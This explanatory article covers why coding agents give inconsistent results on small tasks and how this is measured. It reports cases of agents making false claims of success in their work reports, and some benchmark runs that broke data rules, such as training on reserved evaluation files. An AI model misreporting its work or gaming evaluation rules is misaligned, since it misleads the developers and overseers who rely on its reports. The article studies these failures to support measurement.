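# How reliable language models are on small coding tasks: inconsistent results and false claims of success

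## What happens when a model is given a small coding task?

A language model is a program that predicts what is likely to come next in a text. It writes letters, summaries and computer code by adding one likely piece of text after another. A coding agent is a language model with access to a programmer's files and command line. It reads, edits and runs code, repeating these steps until it stops and reports to the person who gave it the task. Developers use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for tasks ranging from changing a single number to building a whole application.

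Language models mostly succeed at small coding tasks, but the same model can do a task perfectly on one attempt and fail at it on the next. After failing, it may still report that the task is done. A case from a real project shows what such a report looks like.

### A limit of 100

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), by Yang, He and colleagues, describes an application with a service that looked things up and a user interface where people searched (case r7419). The service returned at most 100 results by default. The agent raised that default to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and search again to "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings".

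The user would still have received 100 results. A program uses a default only when a request doesn't specify a value, and every search the interface sent, including the one triggered by the refresh, specified pageSize=100. The agent had changed the default to 20,000, but the edit didn't have the effect the agent had confidently promised.

The conversation comes from a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The collection contains almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, from more than 700 code repositories whose owners had agreed to publish their logs. From such sessions, Yang and colleagues selected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. Their set therefore excludes false claims that no user questioned.

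### Tokens and sampling

Models handle text as tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word, part of a word, or a single character in the model's vocabulary. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token in its Claude models represents about 3.5 English characters, so a 60-character line is about 17 tokens.

To produce the next token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them (called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities, so a token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T).

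An agent draws thousands of tokens in a run. Suppose the agent in the query-limit case is about to open a file and has only two candidate tokens. One leads to the service's code and has a score of 2, and the other leads to the interface's code and has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent opens the service's code 73% of the time and the interface's code 27% of the time. The split is 88 to 12 at a temperature of 0.5 and 62 to 38 at 2. At 0, the agent always opens the service's code. The scores are invented, but the percentages are calculated from them. In roughly one attempt in four, then, an agent at a temperature of 1 would have found the line with pageSize=100 at this point, and the rest of its work might have gone differently.

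Setting the temperature to 0 does not entirely remove the variation. Anthropic warns in the same glossary that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Its programming interface also rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Pozo Ramos's entry *temperature* on the programming site Real Python. Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model.

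### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. To change a file, it needs a harness, which is the program around the model that gives it tools and controls what input it receives and when it continues. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and each can run different models.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's harness works. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory, and finally the user's request. If the model responds by asking to use a tool, for instance to run a command that prints a file, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model responds with a message to the user instead.

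On the query-limit task, an agent might plausibly search the code for the word "limit", open the file that turns up, replace the 100 with 20,000, perhaps run some tests, and write its reply. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar sequence for the request "fix the failing tests", in which the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Real runs vary a good deal in length. The SWE-chat collection holds about 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls, an average of nearly nine calls per message.

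The model works only from its prompt and what it learned in training. It has access to the whole project, but it sees only the parts that are brought into the prompt. For example, a search for "limit" would miss a line that reads pageSize=100, and unless another step of the run brings that line into the prompt, the model can at best guess that something like it exists. The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long session approaches that length, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. The model may therefore have different information to work from when it receives a small request late in a long session than when it receives the same request at the start.

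In Codex, a turn always ends with a message to the user, and Bolin gives "I added the architecture.md you asked for" as an example. That message is the stop signal, and nothing in the basic loop checks it against the files. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Loop engineering*, the ordinary loop stops when Claude itself judges that it has completed the task or needs more information.

A model can submit work as finished when it hasn't solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One of the models submitted finished work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in 44% of them.

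### Automated tests

The usual external check is a set of automated tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Developers collect hundreds or thousands of tests and run them after every change. Researchers also use tests to score agents. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, applies the agent's edit to the project and runs the project's tests. Agents run tests too, as in Anthropic's example, and this is the main way the model can detect a mistake before it writes its reply.

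A passing test shows only that the code it runs works for the case it checks. Imagine two tests for the query limit, both using a database with 500 findings. The first requests all findings directly from the service, without specifying a limit, and checks that 500 come back. It fails before the agent's edit and passes afterwards. The second searches through the interface, as a user would, and also checks for 500 findings. It fails both before and after the edit. If the project had only the first test, the agent would have seen its change turn a failure into a pass, and the promise to the user would have seemed reasonable.

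In another case from Yang and colleagues, r5260, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, it hung. Jarmak makes the general point that when a reviewer looks over a short, tidy change that passes its tests, the available record may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered, or whether another run would have produced the same result.

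### The work report

The final message of a run usually contains a work report, in which the agent describes what it did and what now works. Many developers read this report instead of the code. Yang and colleagues point out that people who delegate a task rarely follow each action, and that an agent resuming the job later relies on the same reports, so an error in a report can mislead others besides the person who first read it.

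Judging a model's report means comparing each statement in it with the trajectory, the full record of what the model wrote, the commands it issued and the output it got back. Yang and colleagues count a statement as faithful when the records support it in its full scope and under the conditions it covers, and as unfaithful when the records contradict it or it goes identifiably beyond them. A statement is not unfaithful merely because it was not tested. By this standard, an agent may write that it has set the default to 20,000, since the edit is on record, but writing that the user will now see everything would go beyond the record.

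A model's work can be right or wrong, and its report on that work can be true or false, so a run can end in four ways. The table shows all four for the query-limit task. Only the outcome at the bottom right actually happened.

| | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| The work is right | The interface shows all findings, and the agent reports this. | The interface shows all findings, but the agent also reports running tests that it never ran. |
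| The work is wrong | The interface still shows 100. The agent reports that it raised the default and has not checked the interface. | The interface still shows 100. The agent tells the user to refresh and see everything. |

An agent can do a task correctly and still report it falsely. In case r4162 an agent correctly created four new to-do files but reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. An agent can also report unfinished work truthfully. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent with the plugin could have written that initialization with a mock client had completed in 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real program remained to be checked.

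In the bottom row, the code is equally broken on both sides, but the reader tests the interface in one case and moves on in the other. The split between these two kinds of failure seems to depend heavily on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In areas where only the agent could act, it had claimed success in 45 to 48% of the failures. In a telecom area where the simulated customer could also act, the figure was 3%. These are not coding tasks, but the results are a reason not to assume that an agent that fails will also misreport.

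### Three separate questions

The log of r7419 covers a single run, so it can't show how reliably the model succeeds at this task. Given the same request nine more times, the model might have found the pageSize setting in all nine attempts or in none. Measuring its reliability requires starting the same task afresh many times and counting the successes.

To test whether a model can tell when it has failed, researchers ask how confident it is in a piece of work and compare its answers with the actual results. In the query-limit case, the result would presumably depend on whether the prompt had ever included the interface's code. The model could have spotted the conflict only if it had seen that code, though it might have reported lower confidence even without it.

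To see whether the model reports a failure, one compares its report with the trajectory. An agent that cannot detect its failure, such as a broken interface, can still write a true report by stating what it changed and what it did not check. Yang and colleagues caution that rewarding agents only for avoiding false statements favours agents that leave things out, since an empty report contains no errors.

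The questions are worth keeping separate because their answers call for different remedies. If a model fails occasionally at random, running it again may help. If it cannot recognise its failures, asking it to review its work will not do much, and the check has to come from outside the model. If the trajectory already contains evidence of failure but the model reports success, its reporting needs to be fixed.

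### Why the subject puzzles people

By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses this ability as a time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with a probability of 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, against about five for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the newest models had nearly exhausted METR's supply of hard tasks. Stronger models have appeared since. A developer who has seen an agent complete a day's work in one go will not expect it to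 make a mistake with something as simple as a page size.

The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and some of the surprise comes from reading it as a guarantee. Models generally do better on shorter tasks, but the improvement is uneven. Fithian recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Within that range, the fact that a task looks quick to a person is little reason to expect an agent to do it more reliably.

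The kind of task may affect success more than its length does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. In October the rate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied much more by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

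An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently a model solves the same task. Suppose that model A solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks every time and never solves the others, while model B solves every task on half of its attempts. If the benchmark runs each task once, both score about 50%. A developer could learn which tasks not to give model A. Model B may fail any task, including one it solved yesterday, so the developer can't learn which tasks to avoid, but retrying a failed task is worthwhile.

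## How often does the same model get a different result on the same task?

Researchers use three measures to describe an agent's results over repeated runs. pass@1 is the chance that a single run solves a task, averaged over the benchmark, and most published scores estimate it. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs solves the task, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs do.

If a model has the same probability p of succeeding at a task on every run, and the runs are independent, then pass@1 is p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark's figure for each metric is the average over its tasks.

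Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Agent B has about a 1% chance (0.4^5) of failing a given task five times in a row and about a 7.8% chance (0.6^5) of solving it five times in a row.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |

pass^k is the figure that matters for a chore that an agent does every night without supervision. pass@k is only useful to someone who can recognise the successful run. Without a test that goes through the interface, five attempts at the query limit might have produced five confident reports and no good way to choose between them.

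In practice p is unknown, so researchers run each task m times and count c successes. They estimate pass^k as the chance that k runs picked at random from the m are all successes, which is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes divided by the number of ways to pick k from all m. With six successes in ten runs, there are 252 ways to pick five runs, and six of those contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 2.4%. There are only four failures, so every group of five includes a success and the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. These estimates are crude for one task (if p is 0.6, the true values are 7.8% and 99%), but the average over hundreds of tasks is much steadier.

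### Short functions in 2023

The problem is older than coding agents. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent ChatGPT an identical request five times for each of 829 programming problems. The model wrote one answer per request and could not run or correct its code.

The smallest problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written exercises that each require one function and have an average of about nine tests. On about 40% of them, one of the five answers passed every test and another passed none. On 48%, no test produced the same output from all five answers.

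These figures come from models that are long out of date and could not test their own code, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail on such an exercise. They do show that the same request, even for a tiny task, can produce a completely correct program on one attempt and a completely wrong one on another. Ouyang and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on code generation with language models and found that only 21% took this variation into account.

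### Ten runs of the same benchmark

The habit of running each task once carried over to agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. They used three models with openly available weights, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. These were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. They combined each model with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran all 500 tasks ten times with each of the twelve combinations, for 60,000 runs in total.

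One of the 500 tasks asks for one new method on the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. The class splits long lists into pages. In one run, Qwen3-32B put the method in the right place and solved the task. In another run with the same settings, it found the right file but inserted the method at the wrong point, which made the file invalid Python.

Each run through the 500 tasks also gives a score for the whole benchmark. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, in a harness called R2E-Gym, averaged 34.4%, with scores from 31.6% to 37.0%. Someone who ran it twice could have seen a gain of five points when nothing had changed. The spread was no smaller at temperature 0.

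A score on a 500-task benchmark is an average of 500 results, so lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out. Agent B would typically score within about 2.2 points of 60% (the standard deviation is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 500), although its result on any particular task would be close to a coin toss. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and scores that steady are compatible with a lot of variation on individual tasks.

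DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five runs (pass^5). If it always solved the same tasks, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual results lie between these extremes. The agent solves some tasks nearly every time, never solves many others, and solves the rest inconsistently. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 shows that five runs would include both a success and a failure on about 37% of the tasks.

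Devstral-2 did better in nano-agent, a minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote. Its pass@1 was 63.5%, its pass@5 76.2% and its pass^5 49.1%, so about 27% of tasks would give mixed results over five runs. Bjarnason and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are more consistent, but consistency seems to depend on the harness as well as the model. In their R2E-Gym runs at temperature 0, the same model solved only 35.4% of tasks on a single run and gained 24.9 points from five attempts, the largest gain of any combination.

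The spread also determines how many runs a fair comparison needs. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between two agents, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 16 × (s/d)² runs of each agent, where s is the standard deviation from run to run. For a typical s of 1.5 points, each agent needs 36 runs of the whole benchmark to detect a one-point gain, nine to detect a two-point gain, and two to detect a five-point gain. A published improvement of two or three points based on one run of each agent may therefore be luck.

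### Requests from a developer's ordinary day

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on tasks meant to be closer to daily work than those in existing benchmarks. Its 16 scenarios, mainly in Java, are based on programmers' accounts of what they had done that day or the day before, and on how people used the team's own coding assistant. A second language model plays the user in each scenario, once as a relaxed person and once as an irritated and occasionally rude one, which makes 32 test points. The automated checks include running the project's tests and looking at which files the agent changed. A test point passes only if every check passes.

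Podivilov and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times on all 32 points. It passed 15 of them every time and failed one every time. Its results varied on the other 16. It passed three of these in one run, five in two runs, four in three runs and four in four runs.

Put in the same terms as the SWE-bench results, the five runs look like this. Agents A and B are the invented ones.

| | Five successes | Mixed results | Five failures |
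|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Agent B | 8% | 91% | 1% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 47% | 50% | 3% |

The overall quality score varied little across the five runs, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. This score averages the automated checks with five ratings from a language model that reviews the trajectory. Podivilov and colleagues conclude that their small benchmark is stable, and for ranking agents it probably is. But two runs picked at random differ on average on about eight of the 32 points, so a stable average doesn't mean that a particular request will get the same result each time.

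Two design choices may raise the share of points that flip. Podivilov and colleagues picked GLM-5.1 because it was a mid-range model, good enough to finish many scenarios but unreliable enough to show the variation. A language model also plays the user, so the user's messages may differ between runs, and the agent may not face the same conversation each time.

### A score for consistency alone

pass^k mixes two properties. Agent A's results never vary, yet its pass^5 is only 60%, because it can't do four of the tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure steadiness separately from ability. Their Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA sets questions for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, read files and reason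 in several steps, and the group used 165 of them. tau-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group kept the remaining 26.

The group ran each model on each task five times, with the temperature set to 0 wherever the model allowed it. In further runs, it reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and changed the format of the data. It also asked the models how confident they were. It used the results to calculate twelve measures of reliability. One of them, outcome consistency, is the degree to which repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure.

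If a share p of the runs on a task succeeds, the task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The benchmark's score is the average outcome consistency of its tasks.

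The preprint of the study used a different formula, and it was wrong. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, the score for a task was 1 minus the sample variance of the runs divided by p(1 − p), with negative results raised to 0. The sample variance divides by K − 1, where K is the number of runs, so for pass-or-fail results it always equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). With five runs, dividing it by p(1 − p) gives 1.25 for every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. Each of those tasks therefore gets a score of −0.25, which is raised to 0.

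| Successes in five runs | Corrected score | Preprint's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 0 |

So the preprint's average was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That is a meaningful number, but it counts a task where one run differed the same as a task where the runs split three to two. Four readers reported the mistake, and the group corrected it in the final version. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results site, explains this correction and another change made at the same time. The agents had been able to get the GAIA answers, for instance from a file in their own folder or from copies of the benchmark online, and the group blocked that access. Differences between the preprint's figures and the final ones therefore don't come from the formula alone.

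An agent that tossed a coin on every task would average about 0.2 on the corrected score, not 0, because five random runs don't always split as evenly as they can, and sometimes all five agree by chance. With only five runs per task, the lower end of the scale is out of reach in practice. The group says it wanted to describe the runs it had observed, not to estimate an underlying rate.

On the Princeton site, outcome consistency for the 15 agents, over both benchmarks, ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means that even the most consistent agent had mixed results on 14% to 20% of tasks. A score of 0.55 means that the least consistent agent had mixed results on 47% to 70%. The exact share depends on how evenly the runs on each task split between success and failure.

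An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent, so an inaccurate agent can have a high consistency score. The least accurate agent on the site succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, nearly the same as the 0.81 of an agent that succeeds on 79.1%. The lowest consistency, 0.55, is for an agent that succeeds on 50.3%.

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because an agent's accuracy limits how inconsistent it can be, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can't have an outcome consistency below 0.36, which is what it would get with an 80% chance on every task. An agent that succeeds half the time can score as low as 0. When a model improves from 50% to 80%, some of the rise in consistency can therefore come from the higher accuracy alone, so a consistency score means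 little without the accuracy.

Across runs of the same task, agents also tended to use the same kinds of actions but in a different order, and their token use fluctuated, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room to vary because they know more ways to solve a task.

Neither benchmark is about coding, and the group ran each one with a single harness that was not Claude Code or Codex, so the scores don't apply directly to coding agents. The formula can still be used for them. Applied to the 32 points of AgentLens, it gives GLM-5.1 an outcome consistency of 0.59, near the bottom of Princeton's range. Podivilov and colleagues had picked that model because it was unreliable.

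### When the result is a matter of degree

Pass-or-fail scores don't show how good a successful result is. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents the same machine-learning task far more times than a normal benchmark does. The agent has to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The starting program scores 0.7148.

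The main experiment paired each of three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Each of the six pairings ran the task 52 times under the same settings, for a total of 312 runs.

Scores varied about as much between runs of the same pairing as average scores did between the best and worst pairings. The standard deviation among runs of a single pairing was typically 0.0107, and the average scores of the six pairings lay within 0.0095 of each other. Two runs of the same pairing differed by 0.0147 on average, around half of what a typical run gained over the starting program. Very little of this difference came from the measurement, since retraining a delivered program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

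How reliable these agents seem depends on what counts as success. Every run that kept to the rules improved on the starting program, the weakest by only 0.0007, so if any improvement counts, all of these runs succeeded. But with a pass mark of 0.74, OpenCode with GLM-5.3 Flash would have succeeded in only about half of its runs, because its median score was 0.7402. A pass-or-fail benchmark sets such a mark for every task, and an agent that usually scores near the mark will look inconsistent even if the quality of its work varies only slightly.

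Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, either by training on a file reserved for evaluation or by computing features from the batch of flights that the program was supposed to score. The same agents, with the same instructions, usually followed the rules. The seven highest scores in the experiment all came from these ten runs, so anyone who picked the highest-scoring run would have picked one that broke the rules.

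A developer choosing between two agents might try each of them three times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared all possible sets of three runs from two agents using the same model, and the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44% of cases. By the rule of thumb that Bjarnason and colleagues used, telling the agents in this experiment apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. Making a few attempts and keeping the best result that follows the rules takes far fewer runs, and it worked well here.

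### How much of this concerns small tasks?

The flight job is not a small task, since the agent may run 40 experiments and use five hours of processor time. The HumanEval functions are the clearest small tasks, followed by items such as the Paginator method in SWE-bench Verified, which also includes larger repairs. Bjarnason and colleagues report their results for all 500 tasks together, and AgentLens has only 16 scenarios, too few to show much about the effect of task size.

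In their 2023 data, Ouyang and colleagues found that longer problem descriptions went with less similar answers and more errors. On 76% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competition problems, no test gave the same output for all five answers. The share was still 48% on HumanEval, whose descriptions are less than a quarter as long.

Today's agents fail much less often on tasks of that size, but developers also give them many more of these tasks. If an agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each small task and a developer gives it 20 in a day, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At least one simple request would then fail on nearly two days out of three. The failure looks inexplicable because the agent would usually get the same request right on another attempt.

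The only results split by difficulty for recent models come from GAIA, which has three levels, from simple lookups to problems that require the agent to coordinate several tools. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easy level to the hard one, and the direction depended on the model. Some models became more consistent as tasks got harder, probably because they failed the hard ones every time. A strong model whose success rate drops from 90% on easy tasks to 50% on hard ones would become less consistent, because results vary most when the chance of success is near 50%. Such a model would be most consistent on easy tasks but would still fail them one time in ten.

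## Why does the same request produce different results?

A developer can send a model the same request word for word and get different results. Some of the variation comes from randomness in how the model generates text, and some comes from the servers and tools around it.

### Sampling and near-ties

The random draw of each token matters more when the leading candidates' scores are closer. With only two candidates whose scores differ by d, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)) at temperature T.

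| Temperature | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 62% | 92% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The middle column shows the earlier example of an agent choosing which file to open. The left column shows a near-tie, which hardly changes when the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5. Lowering the temperature to make an agent more consistent removes most of the unlikely choices, but near-ties remain almost coin tosses until the temperature is near 0.

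Many near-ties are between two ways of wording the same thing, but others affect what an agent does. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an invented customer-service agent with four possible next actions. At a temperature of 1, it looks up the order 64% of the time, passes the case to a person 20%, asks a question 14% and refuses 2%. It looks up the order 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 45% at 2.

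Even when each choice is nearly certain, a long text can easily include some less likely tokens. If the likeliest token has a 99% probability at every position, a 300-token message (roughly 1,000 characters) has only a 5% chance of using the likeliest token every time.

The draws come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so they are not strictly random, and the same seed gives the same draws. Hydari and Iqbal include a short program in which two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, sample identical text from one seed. Sampling with a fixed seed would therefore be repeatable if the model's probabilities were exactly the same each time, but on a shared server they often aren't.

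### Why temperature 0 still varies

Identical requests can produce different text even at temperature 0, where the model doesn't choose words at random. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced these differences to the order in which computers add numbers.

A model's scores come from very long sums. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. Real machines keep more digits, but the order can still change the total. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

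Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation, the unpredictable timing of cores in graphics processors (GPUs), is wrong for language models. A GPU splits a sum among many cores, and if they finish in an unpredictable order, the additions happen in an unpredictable order too. But the operations that a model uses to compute its scores don't depend on which core finishes first. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result matched to the last bit.

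Other users' requests can change the order of the additions. To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch. The GPU programs that do the sums, called kernels, split each sum into pieces, and how they split it can depend on the size of the batch. A request batched with thirty others may have its numbers added in a different order than the same request sent at a quiet hour. The server is deterministic, since the same requests in the same batches would get the same answers. But users don't control what others send, so the answer to the same request varies with the load.

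To measure how much the output varied, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

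The lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new kernels were slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version of them took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, against 26 seconds for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method. Operators have to switch it on, so someone using a hosted model usually can't count on it.

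### Calculations that the server reuses

Agents are exposed to another kind of rounding difference, caused by prefix caching. The harness resends the whole prompt at every step, so the server has just processed most of the text in each request. To save time, servers store the intermediate results for that text and reuse them. A server that reuses stored results groups its additions differently from one that recomputes them, so its rounding can differ.

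*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, using ten configurations of small open-weight models at temperature 0. The server handled one request at a time, so batching played no part. With reuse switched off, a second pass through the tasks matched the first in all 800 cases, down to the probability of every token. Switching reuse on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the configuration.

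Repeated passes with reuse on also differed from each other, because the server still held results from earlier requests. When the experimenters reset the stored results to the same state before each run, every run gave identical output. The next answer therefore depends partly on what the server processed earlier, which the user can't see or set.

Rounding differences this small can change a token only when the top two candidates have nearly equal scores. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that in a compressed version of one 7-billion-parameter model, the token changed at 19 of the 42 positions where the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart, and at none of the 8,038 where they were more than 3 apart. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across GPUs and batch sizes, and also found a significant effect for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near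 0 or 1.

Most of these changes don't affect whether the answer is right. On 500 school mathematics problems, reusing stored results changed the text of 45% of the answers, but only 12 answers switched between right and wrong. Nine became right and three became wrong, a net change too small to distinguish from chance. These problems were short and self-contained, though, and the same models solved too few of the multi-step tasks to show how reusing stored results affects success on them.

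### Hosted models that change

Most developers use a model over the internet, and its name can stay the same while the machines and software behind it change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the one-letter prompt "x" over two weeks and recorded how the token probabilities fluctuated. It notes that a provider is likely to send successive requests to different GPUs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names in their flight-delay experiment, but point out that no team using a hosted model can fix the build, the server load or the request routing.

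Sometimes the provider introduces a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs from August and September of that year. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of these requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one developer could have a bad session while a colleague noticed nothing.

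Another of the bugs occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The third could remove the most likely token from consideration. According to Anthropic, whether this happened depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran just before, so the same prompt "might work perfectly on one request and fail on the next."

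Anthropic says in the same report that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. This claim is compatible with the batching effect, which can change individual answers without making them worse on average.

The harness can change as well. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints from that spring to three changes in the company's products: a different default amount of reasoning, a caching change that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the code. Developers who called the models without Anthropic's harness saw no difference. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, and Anthropic says the result looked like a broad, inconsistent decline in quality. Its tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

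Faults like these can explain a week of poor results, but a single run can fail without them. In the repeated-run experiments, researchers kept the settings as constant as they could and still got mixed results within batches of runs.

### Tools and machines

An agent's results also depend on what its tools return. A package index may offer a newer version than it did yesterday, a website may be down, and a test that passes on an idle laptop may exceed its time limit on a busy one. Buchanan, Linderman and Re note in *Benchmarks as Software* that even the fixed test environments of benchmarks drift as the outside software they rely on changes.

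Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much a machine's memory and processor limits affect results. The same Claude model ran in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and only the limits changed. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Under strict limits, a momentary spike in memory use could kill a run, and 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits.

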